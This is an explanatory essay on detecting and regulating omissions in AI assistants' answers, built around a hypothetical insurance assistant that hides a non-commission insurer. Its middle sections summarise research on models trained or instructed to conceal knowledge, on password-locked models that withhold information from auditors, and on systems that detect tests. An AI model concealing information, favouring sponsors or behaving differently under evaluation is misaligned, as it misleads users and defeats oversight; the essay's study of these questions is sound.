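Few organisations can pay people to read 3,000 answers, so most large tests will probably use a language model as the grader. But models have been surprisingly bad at noticing missing content. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy missing about a tenth of its content, and asked which parts were gone. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

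Fu and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the missing lines a model found with the share of its reported lines that really were missing. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it answers had the best average score, 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. But when the researchers added lines to the documents instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

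The likely explanation is that these models work by relating pieces of the text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores improved by 35.7% on average. They also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a model would have trouble finding one missing policy in an otherwise good answer.

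Fu and colleagues published these results in June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current ones may score much higher. It would still be unwise to ask a grader whether anything is missing from an answer. With a reference list, testers can instead ask about each item separately, for instance whether the answer names the fourth insurer's policy. The grader then only has to check for a specific item, which is much closer to the task that models did well in the experiment.

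Testers can also measure how well their grader detects omissions by deleting one item from each of 100 complete answers and counting how many deletions it catches. The share caught is s in the sample-size calculation. They should also include some untouched answers to count false alarms.

A mistake in setting up the grader can also ruin a test. *Just Ask for a Table* reports several such mistakes from its replication of the flight experiments. In one, the grader was given the model's private reasoning as well as the answer the user would see. Because the reasoning mentioned "Sponsoring Partners", the grader counted the sponsorship as disclosed. The models therefore appeared to conceal sponsorship in 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original study. In another, the grader's output limit was so low that it used the whole allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict. The measured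 rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%.

Both mistakes made the models look far better than they were. A company that wanted a reassuring result might not look very hard for errors like these. Anyone who publishes an omission rate should therefore also publish the answers and the grader's instructions, and have people check a random sample of the verdicts.

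### Looking for traces of concealment

Each of these methods requires testers to have some idea of what might be missing or access to the material the system discarded. Testing would be much easier if a model that withheld information left signs of it in the rest of its writing.

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether models that hide what they know about one subject can be identified by their writing on unrelated subjects. They instructed some models to hide their knowledge and trained others to do so, then trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to distinguish these models from honest ones. The classifiers easily identified the models trained to conceal, whose writing had become more repetitive and less fluent, at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that were only instructed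 to conceal were harder to identify, and larger ones were harder still. Above 70 billion parameters, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

The simplest way for a company to hide the fourth insurer from the homeowner is to add a line to the assistant's instructions, which is also the method that leaves the fewest traces. Ashok and colleagues want auditors to be able to test a model without a company's hidden instructions. This would show whether the model itself has information about the fourth insurer's policy, but testers would still need the instructions to find out why the assistant doesn't mention it.

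Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, had more success, though with a different kind of writing. They gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with that secret word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the second model was right up to 79% of the time with some writing models. No story contained the secret word, but a model given "violin" wrote about an old stringed instrument. Telling the models to avoid the whole theme didn't make their stories neutral. A model hiding "patience" wrote about a man throwing plates and speeding down a road, and the second model usually picked the wrong story.

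Short jokes showed no trace of the secret, and neither did essays from most of the models. Stories leave many choices open, such as the setting and the characters, and the secret can influence any of them. A list of three insurance policies leaves very few, so it is probably more like the jokes. The second model also had an advantage over a real investigator, because the researchers told it which word to look for. Somebody who already suspects that the fourth insurer is missing can check the list for its name instead of studying the assistant's imagery.

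### What a gap proves

A test can also find no omission because the system detected the test. Ashok and colleagues describe "password-locked" models, which withhold information unless the prompt contains the right password, so an auditor without the password is in effect testing a different model. An insurance company could do something similar with ordinary software. It could give full lists to accounts that are new, have no purchase history and send evenly worded questions at three in the morning, and shorter lists to everybody else.

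Testers can make this harder by using established accounts, writing as customers write and spreading their questions over several weeks. They can also compare their results with answers that real users agree to share. If the fourth policy appears in 90% of the test answers and 30% of the shared ones, for similar streets and dates, something is treating the two groups differently. That might be personalisation or an attempt to fool testers.

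The result may also go out of date. *Just Ask for a Table* found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of runs, while the original study's figures implied about 71%. It says OpenAI had probably changed the model between the two studies while keeping the name. Testers should therefore save each answer in full, with the date and the exact question. If the company later says that its assistant lists the fourth policy, that may be true even if the assistant left it out when the homeowner asked.

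Even a real and recent gap doesn't show that anyone intended it, since a bug or an old price list could cause the same gap as a commission would. Randomly assigning sponsors in an experiment can show that sponsorship caused the gap, but the company may still never have asked for it. Its assistant may have learned to favor sponsors from training that rewarded completed sales, if most of the policies it could sell came from sponsors.

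The FTC doesn't have to prove intent in a deception case, so a well-documented omission of something that matters to buyers could support one. Intent matters more if an authority wants to reserve its largest penalties for deliberate steering. Testers can show that the fourth policy was missing from 190 of 200 answers, but someone has to read the company's contracts, its instructions to the assistant and its database to find out why.

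## Regulators, auditors and watchdogs that look for themselves

A regulator can sometimes demand a company's contracts and instructions. An auditor may see them because the company has to give access to its files. An independent watchdog organisation investigates products from outside, usually without these documents.

| | Regulators | Auditors | Watchdogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Public material, plus company records if the law lets them demand these | Internal records relevant to the audit | What any customer can see, plus leaks |
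| Who pays | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Usually the audited company | Mostly foundations and donors |
| Whom they answer to | Governments, courts or a governing council | The company, within rules set by law | Their boards, funders and readers |
| What follows from a finding | Orders, fines or withdrawal of the product | A report that a regulator may act on | Publicity, or a complaint to somebody with power |

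### Scanning advertisements

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) used to rely mainly on complaints. In 2012 it spent 67% of its resources on them and 5% on proactive work. By the end of 2025 the figures were 38% and 45%, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the rules that the ASA applies.)

The change depended on software. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes how the authority collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, along with posts by influencers. AI models pick out those on a particular topic and flag possible breaches, and staff decide whether to act. The system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025.

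Businesses amended or withdrew 33,903 advertisements in 2024 because of the ASA and CAP's work. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024*, 94% of these corrections came from proactive monitoring and 6% from complaints. The 2025 report gives a total of 22,383 corrections but doesn't say how many came from each.

The 94% probably overstates what scanning can do. Most of the corrected advertisements were for prescription-only medicines, which businesses may not advertise to the public. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* records only 399 corrections in 2025 that concerned anything else. Software can easily spot the name of a medicine or a picture of an injection pen. The ASA's formal rulings may be a better guide to harder cases. Its data scientists identified the cases behind 68 of the 298 rulings it published in 2025, or 23%.

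Scanning can also find omissions if a rule specifies what an advertisement must include. In December 2025 the ASA ruled against advertisements that invited people to invest in art without mentioning the risks. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights December 2025* lists this among the cases that the ASA's software found. A novice investor is unlikely to have complained about a missing warning. In another project, the ASA used language models to check nearly 6,000 alcohol advertisements against all its rules on alcohol. About 96% seemed to comply, but 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, and many didn't clearly state the drink's alcohol content.

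The home insurance list is harder because no rule names the policies it must include, but the ASA does have a general test. The ASA's *Omission of Material Information* explains that an advertisement can mislead by leaving out something the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by providing it too late. It is enough that a significant minority of consumers would be misled. In research for the ASA, many participants accepted that an online advertisement might leave details for the page it linked to, as long as they could read them before buying. The homeowner's list has no such page, because it links only to the three policies it names.

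The ASA says it will apply its rules to advertisements placed in AI products, so it might have jurisdiction over the homeowner's list if the commissions make that list an advertisement. But it couldn't collect the list the way it collects a search advertisement, because the list exists only in her conversation. Its staff would have to ask the assistant questions themselves.

Regulators have already done something similar with websites. In 2024 the ASA created five online profiles, two of which resembled children's, and recorded the advertisements they received on 55 websites and 20 YouTube channels popular with under-18s. Of the 82,657 advertisements served, 133 were age-restricted and reached a child or neutral profile. A similar test for insurance could use invented homeowners with addresses on streets that flood.

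Advertisers fund most of this work through a voluntary levy of 0.1%, so a £1,000 poster campaign contributes £1. Separate bodies collect the money, and the ASA's *Our funding* states that neither they nor the ASA knows which advertisers pay. An advertiser that refuses to pay still has to follow the rules. However, this model depends on advertising agencies, which handle a shrinking part of the market. Google and Meta have provided extra interim funding while a taskforce looks for a replacement, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. The ASA also relies on them for better access to their ad libraries. Both companies run AI assistants, so if the ASA began testing assistants, it would be testing the products of two of its funders.

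The ASA publishes rulings and can have advertisements taken down, but it can't fine anyone. Statutory regulators can step in when a business refuses to cooperate.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Commission has much stronger powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind most assistants. It has been able to enforce their obligations under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists what it can do:

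- request information and documents from a developer
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It can also interview employees and cut a company off from the EU market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. An investigator with these powers could find out whether a developer had trained its model to prefer sponsors.

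The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these inquiries appears to concern what assistants leave out of their answers.

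Some omissions might still fall within its powers. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission's list includes harmful manipulation. A model that steered millions of voters by leaving out unfavourable facts could plausibly count. A model that secretly favoured some home insurers over others almost certainly wouldn't, because a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market. Developers' other duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and none requires a model to give complete answers.

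The AI Act separately bans purposefully deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Deliberately hiding the fourth insurer might meet the first requirement. The harm requirement is harder to meet, because few people would call a £50 loss significant. But the ban also mentions harm to groups, and the 200,000 users in the earlier example lost £10 million in total.

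The AI Office supervises an assistant if the company that built it also developed the underlying model, or if the assistant is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most of the rest, which would include an insurance service that uses another company's model. The fourth insurer could report a suspected breach through the complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but only if the AI Office supervises that assistant. For an ordinary misleading omission, a consumer authority is probably the better place to report it.

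### Audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also requires conflict-of-interest screening and a published report. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

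That access would be very useful for finding out why an assistant leaves something out, but the auditors' job is to check whether the developer is following the law and its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises that framework as covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. California's similar law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A £10 million loss spread over 200,000 homeowners is far below that threshold. In any case, the insurance service would need an audit only if it was also one of the largest model developers.

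A developer could voluntarily promise in its framework to search its models for undisclosed preferences. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says that auditors must evaluate whether a company is actually complying with its framework, so the auditor might have to check that the developer had done the search. But the law gives developers no reason to make this promise, and the risk that an audit would find they had broken it is a reason to leave it out.

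Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies, which goes further than the law requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator might notice that training rewarded a model for sponsored recommendations before any user saw the model. But the pledges are part of a debate about whether AI development has become dangerously fast, so evaluators will probably concentrate on severe risks. They could also ask each product team for its list of sponsors and the instructions that mention them, which would take little time.

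### Two investigations from outside

Under the scheme Evans and colleagues propose, an independent organisation could test systems already in use and bring any failures it found to an adjudicator, so the scheme wouldn't depend on users noticing them. Watchdogs have already done this for two kinds of product whose users could not see the problem.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the pollution from diesel cars on American roads. Tests in Europe had found that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The council expected cars built for stricter American limits to do better, and was not looking for cheating. The engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove one of the Volkswagens from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

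The BMW generally stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. Owners had no reason to complain, because the cars drove well and nobody can see nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

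The council published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the cars again and found that they still polluted too much, so it and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why its cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, in addition to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion.

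The engineers produced a measurement that Volkswagen couldn't explain, without having to prove intent or read the software. The regulators could insist on an explanation because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell new cars. An insurance assistant normally needs no such approval, so if a watchdog shows that the fourth insurer is missing, the company can say the cause is technical, and the investigation may end there.

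In the second case, the campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook in the UK in 2021. It asked Facebook to show them to adults and to seek clicks but did not specify a gender, so Facebook's algorithm decided who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. A woman who would have applied for the mechanic's job had no way to know that she had missed the advertisement. Global Witness could see the pattern because Facebook tells advertisers the gender breakdown of their audience.

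It ran similar tests in the Netherlands and France and, with women's rights organisations, took the results to equality bodies there. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do about it. Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither body is a court, and their decisions don't bind Meta as a court judgment would.

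Global Witness had to show only that the results were unequal, not that anyone at Meta wanted to exclude women. This helps with omissions that come from training, since a company may not know why its system prefers one option. But the fourth insurer would struggle to copy the method. It doesn't buy a place in the assistant's answers, so the company that runs the assistant sends it no report on who saw its name.

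### Permission to test

Both investigations relied on something anyone could buy, a car or an advertisement. Anyone can open an account with an assistant too, but a useful test may need thousands of questions, and the company can forbid that. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred users from automatically extracting its models' output. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers, saying they had broken its terms.

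In the United States, breaking a company's terms of service to do research is unlikely to be a crime. In 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that academics would not violate the main federal law against hacking by creating false accounts to test job websites for discrimination. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the next year, but a small organisation may avoid a subject if studying it means paying lawyers for months.

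*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers offer good-faith testers a legal safe harbour, meaning the company would not sue them, and a technical safe harbour, meaning it would not suspend their accounts for testing. The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds and leave the tester with an unfinished study.

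A safe harbour limited to security research wouldn't protect someone counting the insurers an assistant leaves out, because a missing insurer isn't a security flaw. A promise from the model's developer wouldn't bind the insurance service that built its assistant on the model. Neither promise would give researchers access to the service's contracts or database.

European law goes further by giving researchers a right to some internal data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. If it approves them, it can require the company to provide data for research into systemic risks. Unlike the AI Act, the Digital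 Services Act expressly includes harm to consumer protection among these risks, so a study of misleading omissions has a reasonable chance of qualifying.

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

These rights cover a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated service. AI summaries in Google Search do, and an assistant inside a very large social network may. A separate chatbot is harder to classify, because the law was written for services that host other people's content or search the web. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, far more than the threshold, so at least that function could qualify. An insurance service with 200,000 users would be too small. The right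 to public data helps little with chatbots, because conversations are private. Researchers would need the logs, and the company would have to remove or protect the personal details in them.

### Employees who know the reason

If the insurance service deliberately excludes insurers that pay no commission, somebody there made that decision and somebody else probably carried it out. Either could explain why those insurers were left out, which a test can't show. An employee's tip also reduces the amount of testing needed, because the tester knows which insurer to look for.

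According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's guilty plea, an employee ignored supervisors' instructions in August 2015 and told California's regulator that the company's cars treated emissions differently during tests. The regulator had already spent more than a year on unexplained measurements, so it could understand the disclosure at once.

Several places now offer employees of AI companies a way to report wrongdoing:

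- The European Commission has a secure online tool for people who work with providers of AI models or systems.
- Illinois will require the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general.
- California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, and they can recover their lawyers' fees.

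New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out.

The American protections have the same limit as the audits. California's, for example, mainly cover employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, and their reports must concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI law. An engineer who drops an insurer from a database and reports it would probably have to rely on other employment laws for protection. The EU's general directive on whistleblowers suits this case better, because it covers breaches of consumer law.

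Employees can report only what they know about and recognise as wrong. A bug that no one has noticed goes unreported, and someone who has worked in insurance sales for years may see nothing strange in a list of paying partners. At a small company, a report containing details that only three people know is hardly anonymous.

### Objections to investigators who choose their own targets

Watchdogs and regulators can both pick their targets for political or commercial reasons, and many critics of the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy suspect the agency of doing so. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI systems and use those bodies for censorship or propaganda.

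A watchdog can measure accurately whatever its motives, and others can check its results if it publishes its questions and the answers it received. California's regulator repeated the Volkswagen tests. American academics had found a similar skew in Facebook's job advertisements in 2019, two years before Global Witness did. But repeating a test doesn't correct a biased choice of targets. A watchdog that tests only companies it dislikes can publish accurate results and still leave readers thinking those companies' competitors are better. It would be more credible if it chose some targets at random and published the tests that found nothing wrong, as the ASA did when most of the alcohol advertisements it checked were compliant.

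Money creates a similar problem, because a developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again the following year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

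AI auditors could work under the same arrangement, with developers paying into a common fund and a regulator assigning the auditors. Illinois's screening for conflicts of interest is a weaker safeguard, because an auditor with no other ties to a developer still depends on that developer for its fee. Watchdogs don't take fees from the companies they test, but a foundation can stop funding work it dislikes, and a rival insurer might pay for a study of commissions. Publishing funders' names helps readers judge the results, but having several funders helps more, because the organisation can then keep operating if it loses one.

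Governments may also retaliate. AP reports that large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before fining another. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the heads of organisations that study online hate and disinformation. Watchdogs in several countries can share data and publish together, so a government can't stop an investigation by threatening one of them. This protects the findings more than the researchers, some of whom will reasonably choose a safer subject.

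Coverage is the most practical difficulty. The EU's AI Office added 38 people in July 2026 to monitor companies around the world. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report describing the office's projected staffing and budget as inadequate and recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few people, the office will probably concentrate on the largest developers, and watchdogs also have reasons to prefer well-known names. Both could easily miss a specialist insurance assistant with 2,000 users.

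Automation makes broad coverage cheaper, but automated searches tend to find whatever is easiest to detect. Prescription-only medicines accounted for about 98% of the corrections that the ASA and CAP secured in 2025, but that figure does not measure their share of misleading advertising. A regulator could reserve a tenth of its tests for assistants chosen at random, whatever their size. Most of those tests would probably find nothing, but they would let the regulator estimate how common omissions are among companies it had no reason to suspect.

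## Organisations with a right to an answer: super-complaints

A watchdog that discovers the fourth insurer is missing can send its evidence to a regulator, but the regulator may be busy with other cases and never reply. In the UK, some organisations can make a super-complaint, a complaint about a systemic problem that the regulator must answer within a set time.

Unlike an ordinary complaint, which describes what happened to one person, a super-complaint describes a pattern that affects many people, none of whom needs to have complained or even noticed. A charity could complain about lists like the homeowner's while she still believed hers was complete, but it would first have to find the omission.

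### The original system

Section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002 introduced super-complaints for consumer markets. The government designates organisations that represent consumers, and any of them can complain that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers' interests. The regulator, now the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), must publish a response within 90 days, giving its reasons and stating what action it will take, if any.

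Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice on money and legal problems, has been able to make super-complaints since 2002. It made its fourth in September 2018, according to MoneySavingExpert (2018), a consumer finance website. That is about one every four years, so the charity has presumably saved them for large problems.

Other regulators have since adopted the idea. Bristows' *Ofcom’s new super-complaints regime under the Online Safety Act enters force* mentions similar procedures at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, and the Payment Systems Regulator.

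### The loyalty penalty

The fourth super-complaint from Citizens Advice concerned the "loyalty penalty", the extra amount that long-standing customers pay over new customers for the same service. It covered five markets: mobile phones, broadband, cash savings, mortgages and home insurance. In *Excessive prices for disengaged consumers*, Citizens Advice claimed that 8 in 10 bill payers were paying significantly more because they had stayed with a provider.

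Citizens Advice put the total at more than £4 billion a year and the average penalty at £877, or 3% of a household's annual spending. The £877 is probably the total for someone who pays the penalty in several markets at once, because £4 billion divided by £877 gives fewer than five million people, and estimates for home insurance alone reached more than 12 million.

Many of these customers didn't know they were overpaying. The CMA's *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018), its response to the super-complaint, describes "stealth" price rises at each renewal that could add up to a large increase without the customer noticing. Some people didn't know they could save much by switching, and others wrongly believed that staying would pay off in the end. But the harm was only partly unnoticed, because the CMA also found customers who felt ripped off, and some who knew about the savings and didn't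 think them worth the trouble.

An organisation can document a loyalty penalty by comparing what new and old customers pay, without asking customers whether they feel cheated. Companies advertise their prices for new customers, so half of that data is already public. An AI assistant's answers are private, so an organisation documenting omissions would have to collect the answers itself.

The CMA responded on 19 December 2018, eight days before the deadline given in the CMA's *'Loyalty penalty' super-complaint*. It agreed that the problem was serious and cited existing estimates of around £4 billion a year. It admitted that it and other regulators had not done enough and had relied too heavily on informing consumers. It recommended eight reforms, including action against harmful business practices, publishing the size of each supplier's penalty, and price limits where vulnerable customers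 were suffering.

Most of the work then passed to the FCA and to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The CMA's *Loyalty penalty update* describes what they had done by December 2020:

| Market | Main changes by December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Home insurance | The FCA proposed banning insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones |
| Mortgages | The FCA made it easier for some customers to switch, and planned further measures |
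| Cash savings | The FCA proposed a single interest rate for easy-access accounts, then dropped the idea |
| Mobile phones | Major companies except Three made voluntary commitments, and Ofcom required notices about ending contracts and better deals |
| Broadband | Major providers made voluntary commitments, and Ofcom required the same notices |

The insurance ban is the strongest of these measures, because it protects customers who never compare prices. It took effect in January 2022, more than three years after the super-complaint. The FCA had estimated that six million insurance customers paid high prices in 2018 and could have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each. It expected the ban to raise prices for new customers but lower the average price across all customers.

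The FCA and Ofcom were already looking at the five markets when the CMA responded, so these changes were not due to the super-complaint alone. But it did group five separate problems under one name, and the CMA went on publishing progress reports for two years.

### The online safety regime

Organisations can also make super-complaints under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Individuals can report problems to Ofcom, which enforces the Act, but *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains that Ofcom has no power to investigate individual complaints and uses them only to identify trends. Even if the homeowner noticed the missing policy, her own complaint to Ofcom would not start an investigation.

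The rules are in the *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*, which came into force on 31 December 2025. They contain no list of approved organisations. Ofcom instead decides whether each complainant meets four criteria:

- It represents users of regulated services, the public or a particular group of either.
- Its structure and governance allow it to act independently of those services.
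- It routinely makes significant contributions, as an expert, to public discussions about online safety.
- Ofcom can rely on it to take account of the official guidance on super-complaints.

An organisation can take money from an online service, or have someone from one on its board, and still count as independent.

Each complaint must identify a feature of a service or something its provider has done or failed to do. It must also show that this causes, appears to cause or creates a material risk of significant harm to people, a significant effect on lawful free expression, or some other significant adverse impact. The evidence must be relevant, current, objective and detailed enough for Ofcom to check. A complaint about only one service or provider must also be of particular importance or affect a particularly large number of people.

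Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible and another 90 to respond, so an answer should arrive within about four months. Ofcom can pause the count while it waits for more information. An organisation that has qualified within the past five years can ask for a 15-day eligibility decision. Ofcom must then publish a summary of the complaint, its response and its reasons.

Each organisation can normally submit one complaint every six months. Ofcom may reject a complaint that repeats one it considered in the past two years, unless circumstances have materially changed. It may also reject any part that a UK court or another UK regulator is already considering.

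### The dispute over Ofcom's guidance

Ofcom consulted on draft guidance in autumn 2025. Which? (2025), a large British consumer organisation, supported the new system but thought Ofcom had interpreted the regulations too restrictively in many places. For example, the draft suggested that evidence should ideally be no more than 12 months old. Which? replied that careful research often takes longer, and that old data can still be current if the service hasn't changed.

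Ofcom accepted this point in its final guidance, published on 10 February 2026. Its *Statement* (2026), which explains the changes, says Ofcom will consider older evidence if the organisation shows why it is still current.

Which? also objected to a list of research methods that included randomised trials and long-running surveys. It feared the list would deter organisations that couldn't afford such research. Ofcom kept the list but said other methods were acceptable. One of the listed methods, avatar research, uses invented users to see what a service shows different people, so it would suit a test of an insurance assistant.

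In the request that matters most for cases like the homeowner's, Which? asked that organisations have to link the harm to a particular feature only "where feasible", because outsiders often can't see inside a system. Ofcom refused to add the words, but said organisations don't have to prove causation conclusively. This should be enough for a charity that can show the fourth insurer is missing but can't read the company's contracts.

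Ofcom conceded less on who can complain. Which? pointed out that AI may create new harms, and that organisations founded to study them won't have a long record of public comment. A charity for older people might likewise discover a problem without having published anything on online safety. Ofcom replied that the regulations require an organisation to meet all four criteria. It added that an ineligible organisation can still send in its evidence informally, but doing so gives it no right to an answer.

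Technology companies wanted stricter rules. TikTok suggested a limit of one complaint a year and a standard of evidence similar to that of peer-reviewed research, or at least the standard Ofcom applies to its own work. Meta asked for "statistically significant, verifiable and methodology driven evidence". Companies have reason to worry about weak accusations, because Ofcom will usually publish the complainant's name and a summary of the issue before deciding whether the complaint has merit. But the evidence already has to be something Ofcom can verify, and requiring peer review would delay many complaints until the product had changed.

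Ofcom had received no super-complaints by 16 July 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The final guidance had been available for only five months by then, and a good complaint may take longer than that to prepare. If there are still none after another year or two, the argument that the rules are too demanding will look much stronger.

### A super-complaint about the insurance assistant

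Suppose a consumer charity tests the homeowner's assistant and finds the fourth policy missing from 190 of 200 answers about streets that flood. In a trial with the policy added to the list, a third of homeowners choose it. Under Ofcom's rules, its complaint might contain the following:

| What the rules require | What the charity would submit |
|---|---|
| The feature or conduct | The assistant leaves out a suitable insurer that pays no commission, and the company doesn't tell users about commissions |
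| The services concerned | The assistant and the company that runs it |
| The ground for complaint | A significant adverse impact on users |
| Evidence | The 200 answers, the prices of the policies and the results of the trial with homeowners |
| A way to check the evidence | The exact questions and dates, a list of policies on sale, and a statement from the fourth insurer |
| Why a single service matters | About 200,000 users, with an estimated loss of £3.2 million |

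To estimate the loss, the charity takes the 95% of users whose answers probably omitted the policy and assumes that a third of them would have bought it, saving £50 each. That is 200,000 × 0.95 × 1/3 × £50, or about £3.2 million. This is less than the £10 million in the earlier example because it excludes people who would have ignored the cheaper policy. A regulator is more likely to trust a cautious estimate, though the charity would still need a reliable source for the number of users.

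The charity's eligibility is uncertain. It represents consumers and is independent, but it may have spent decades on debt and insurance without contributing much to debates about online safety. It could join a complaint led by an organisation that has contributed more to those debates, because Ofcom assesses only the lead organisation in a joint complaint.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the assistant. As Parliament passed it, the Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that some chatbots fall into these categories, such as those that search several websites or let users share chatbots they have made. The definition of a search engine excludes a service that searches only one website or database. An assistant that looks up policies on many insurers' websites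 might therefore count as a search service, while one that uses only the company's own database probably wouldn't. A company could therefore fall outside the Act because its assistant searches only a database of insurers that pay the company.

This boundary may move. In a March 2026 speech, *Remarks by Melanie Dawes, Ofcom Chief Executive, at the NSPCC*, Dawes said that AI was creating new services and new harms, including from "powerful chatbots", and that Ofcom strongly supports the government's work on strengthening the law.

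Even if the Act covers the assistant, it is poorly suited to complaints about financial loss. "Harm" in the Act means physical or psychological harm, and few people would suffer either from overpaying by £50. The charity would have to rely on the third ground, "significant adverse impact", which has no such definition. Ofcom accepts that this ground could bring in complaints about matters otherwise outside the Act. But Ofcom can't act beyond its powers, so after up to four months it might respond by flagging the problem to another regulator or the government.

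The charity might also struggle to meet the extra test for complaints about a single service. Ofcom has set no minimum number of users, and says that a "particularly large number" could mean a large share of a service's own users. That helps the charity, because the omission affects almost everyone who asks about floods. But Ofcom also expects organisations to reserve super-complaints for the most severe problems. The charity could avoid the test by examining several commission-funded assistants and complaining about them together, if the others have the same fault.

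### Where the insurance complaint belongs

The FCA would be a better place to send it. In the UK, companies that arrange insurance in return for commission generally need the FCA's authorisation, so the FCA may already supervise the company that runs the assistant. The FCA routinely deals with consumers' financial losses, and it could ask to see the commission agreements. The charity would need to be designated to make super-complaints to the FCA, or persuade a designated organisation to act.

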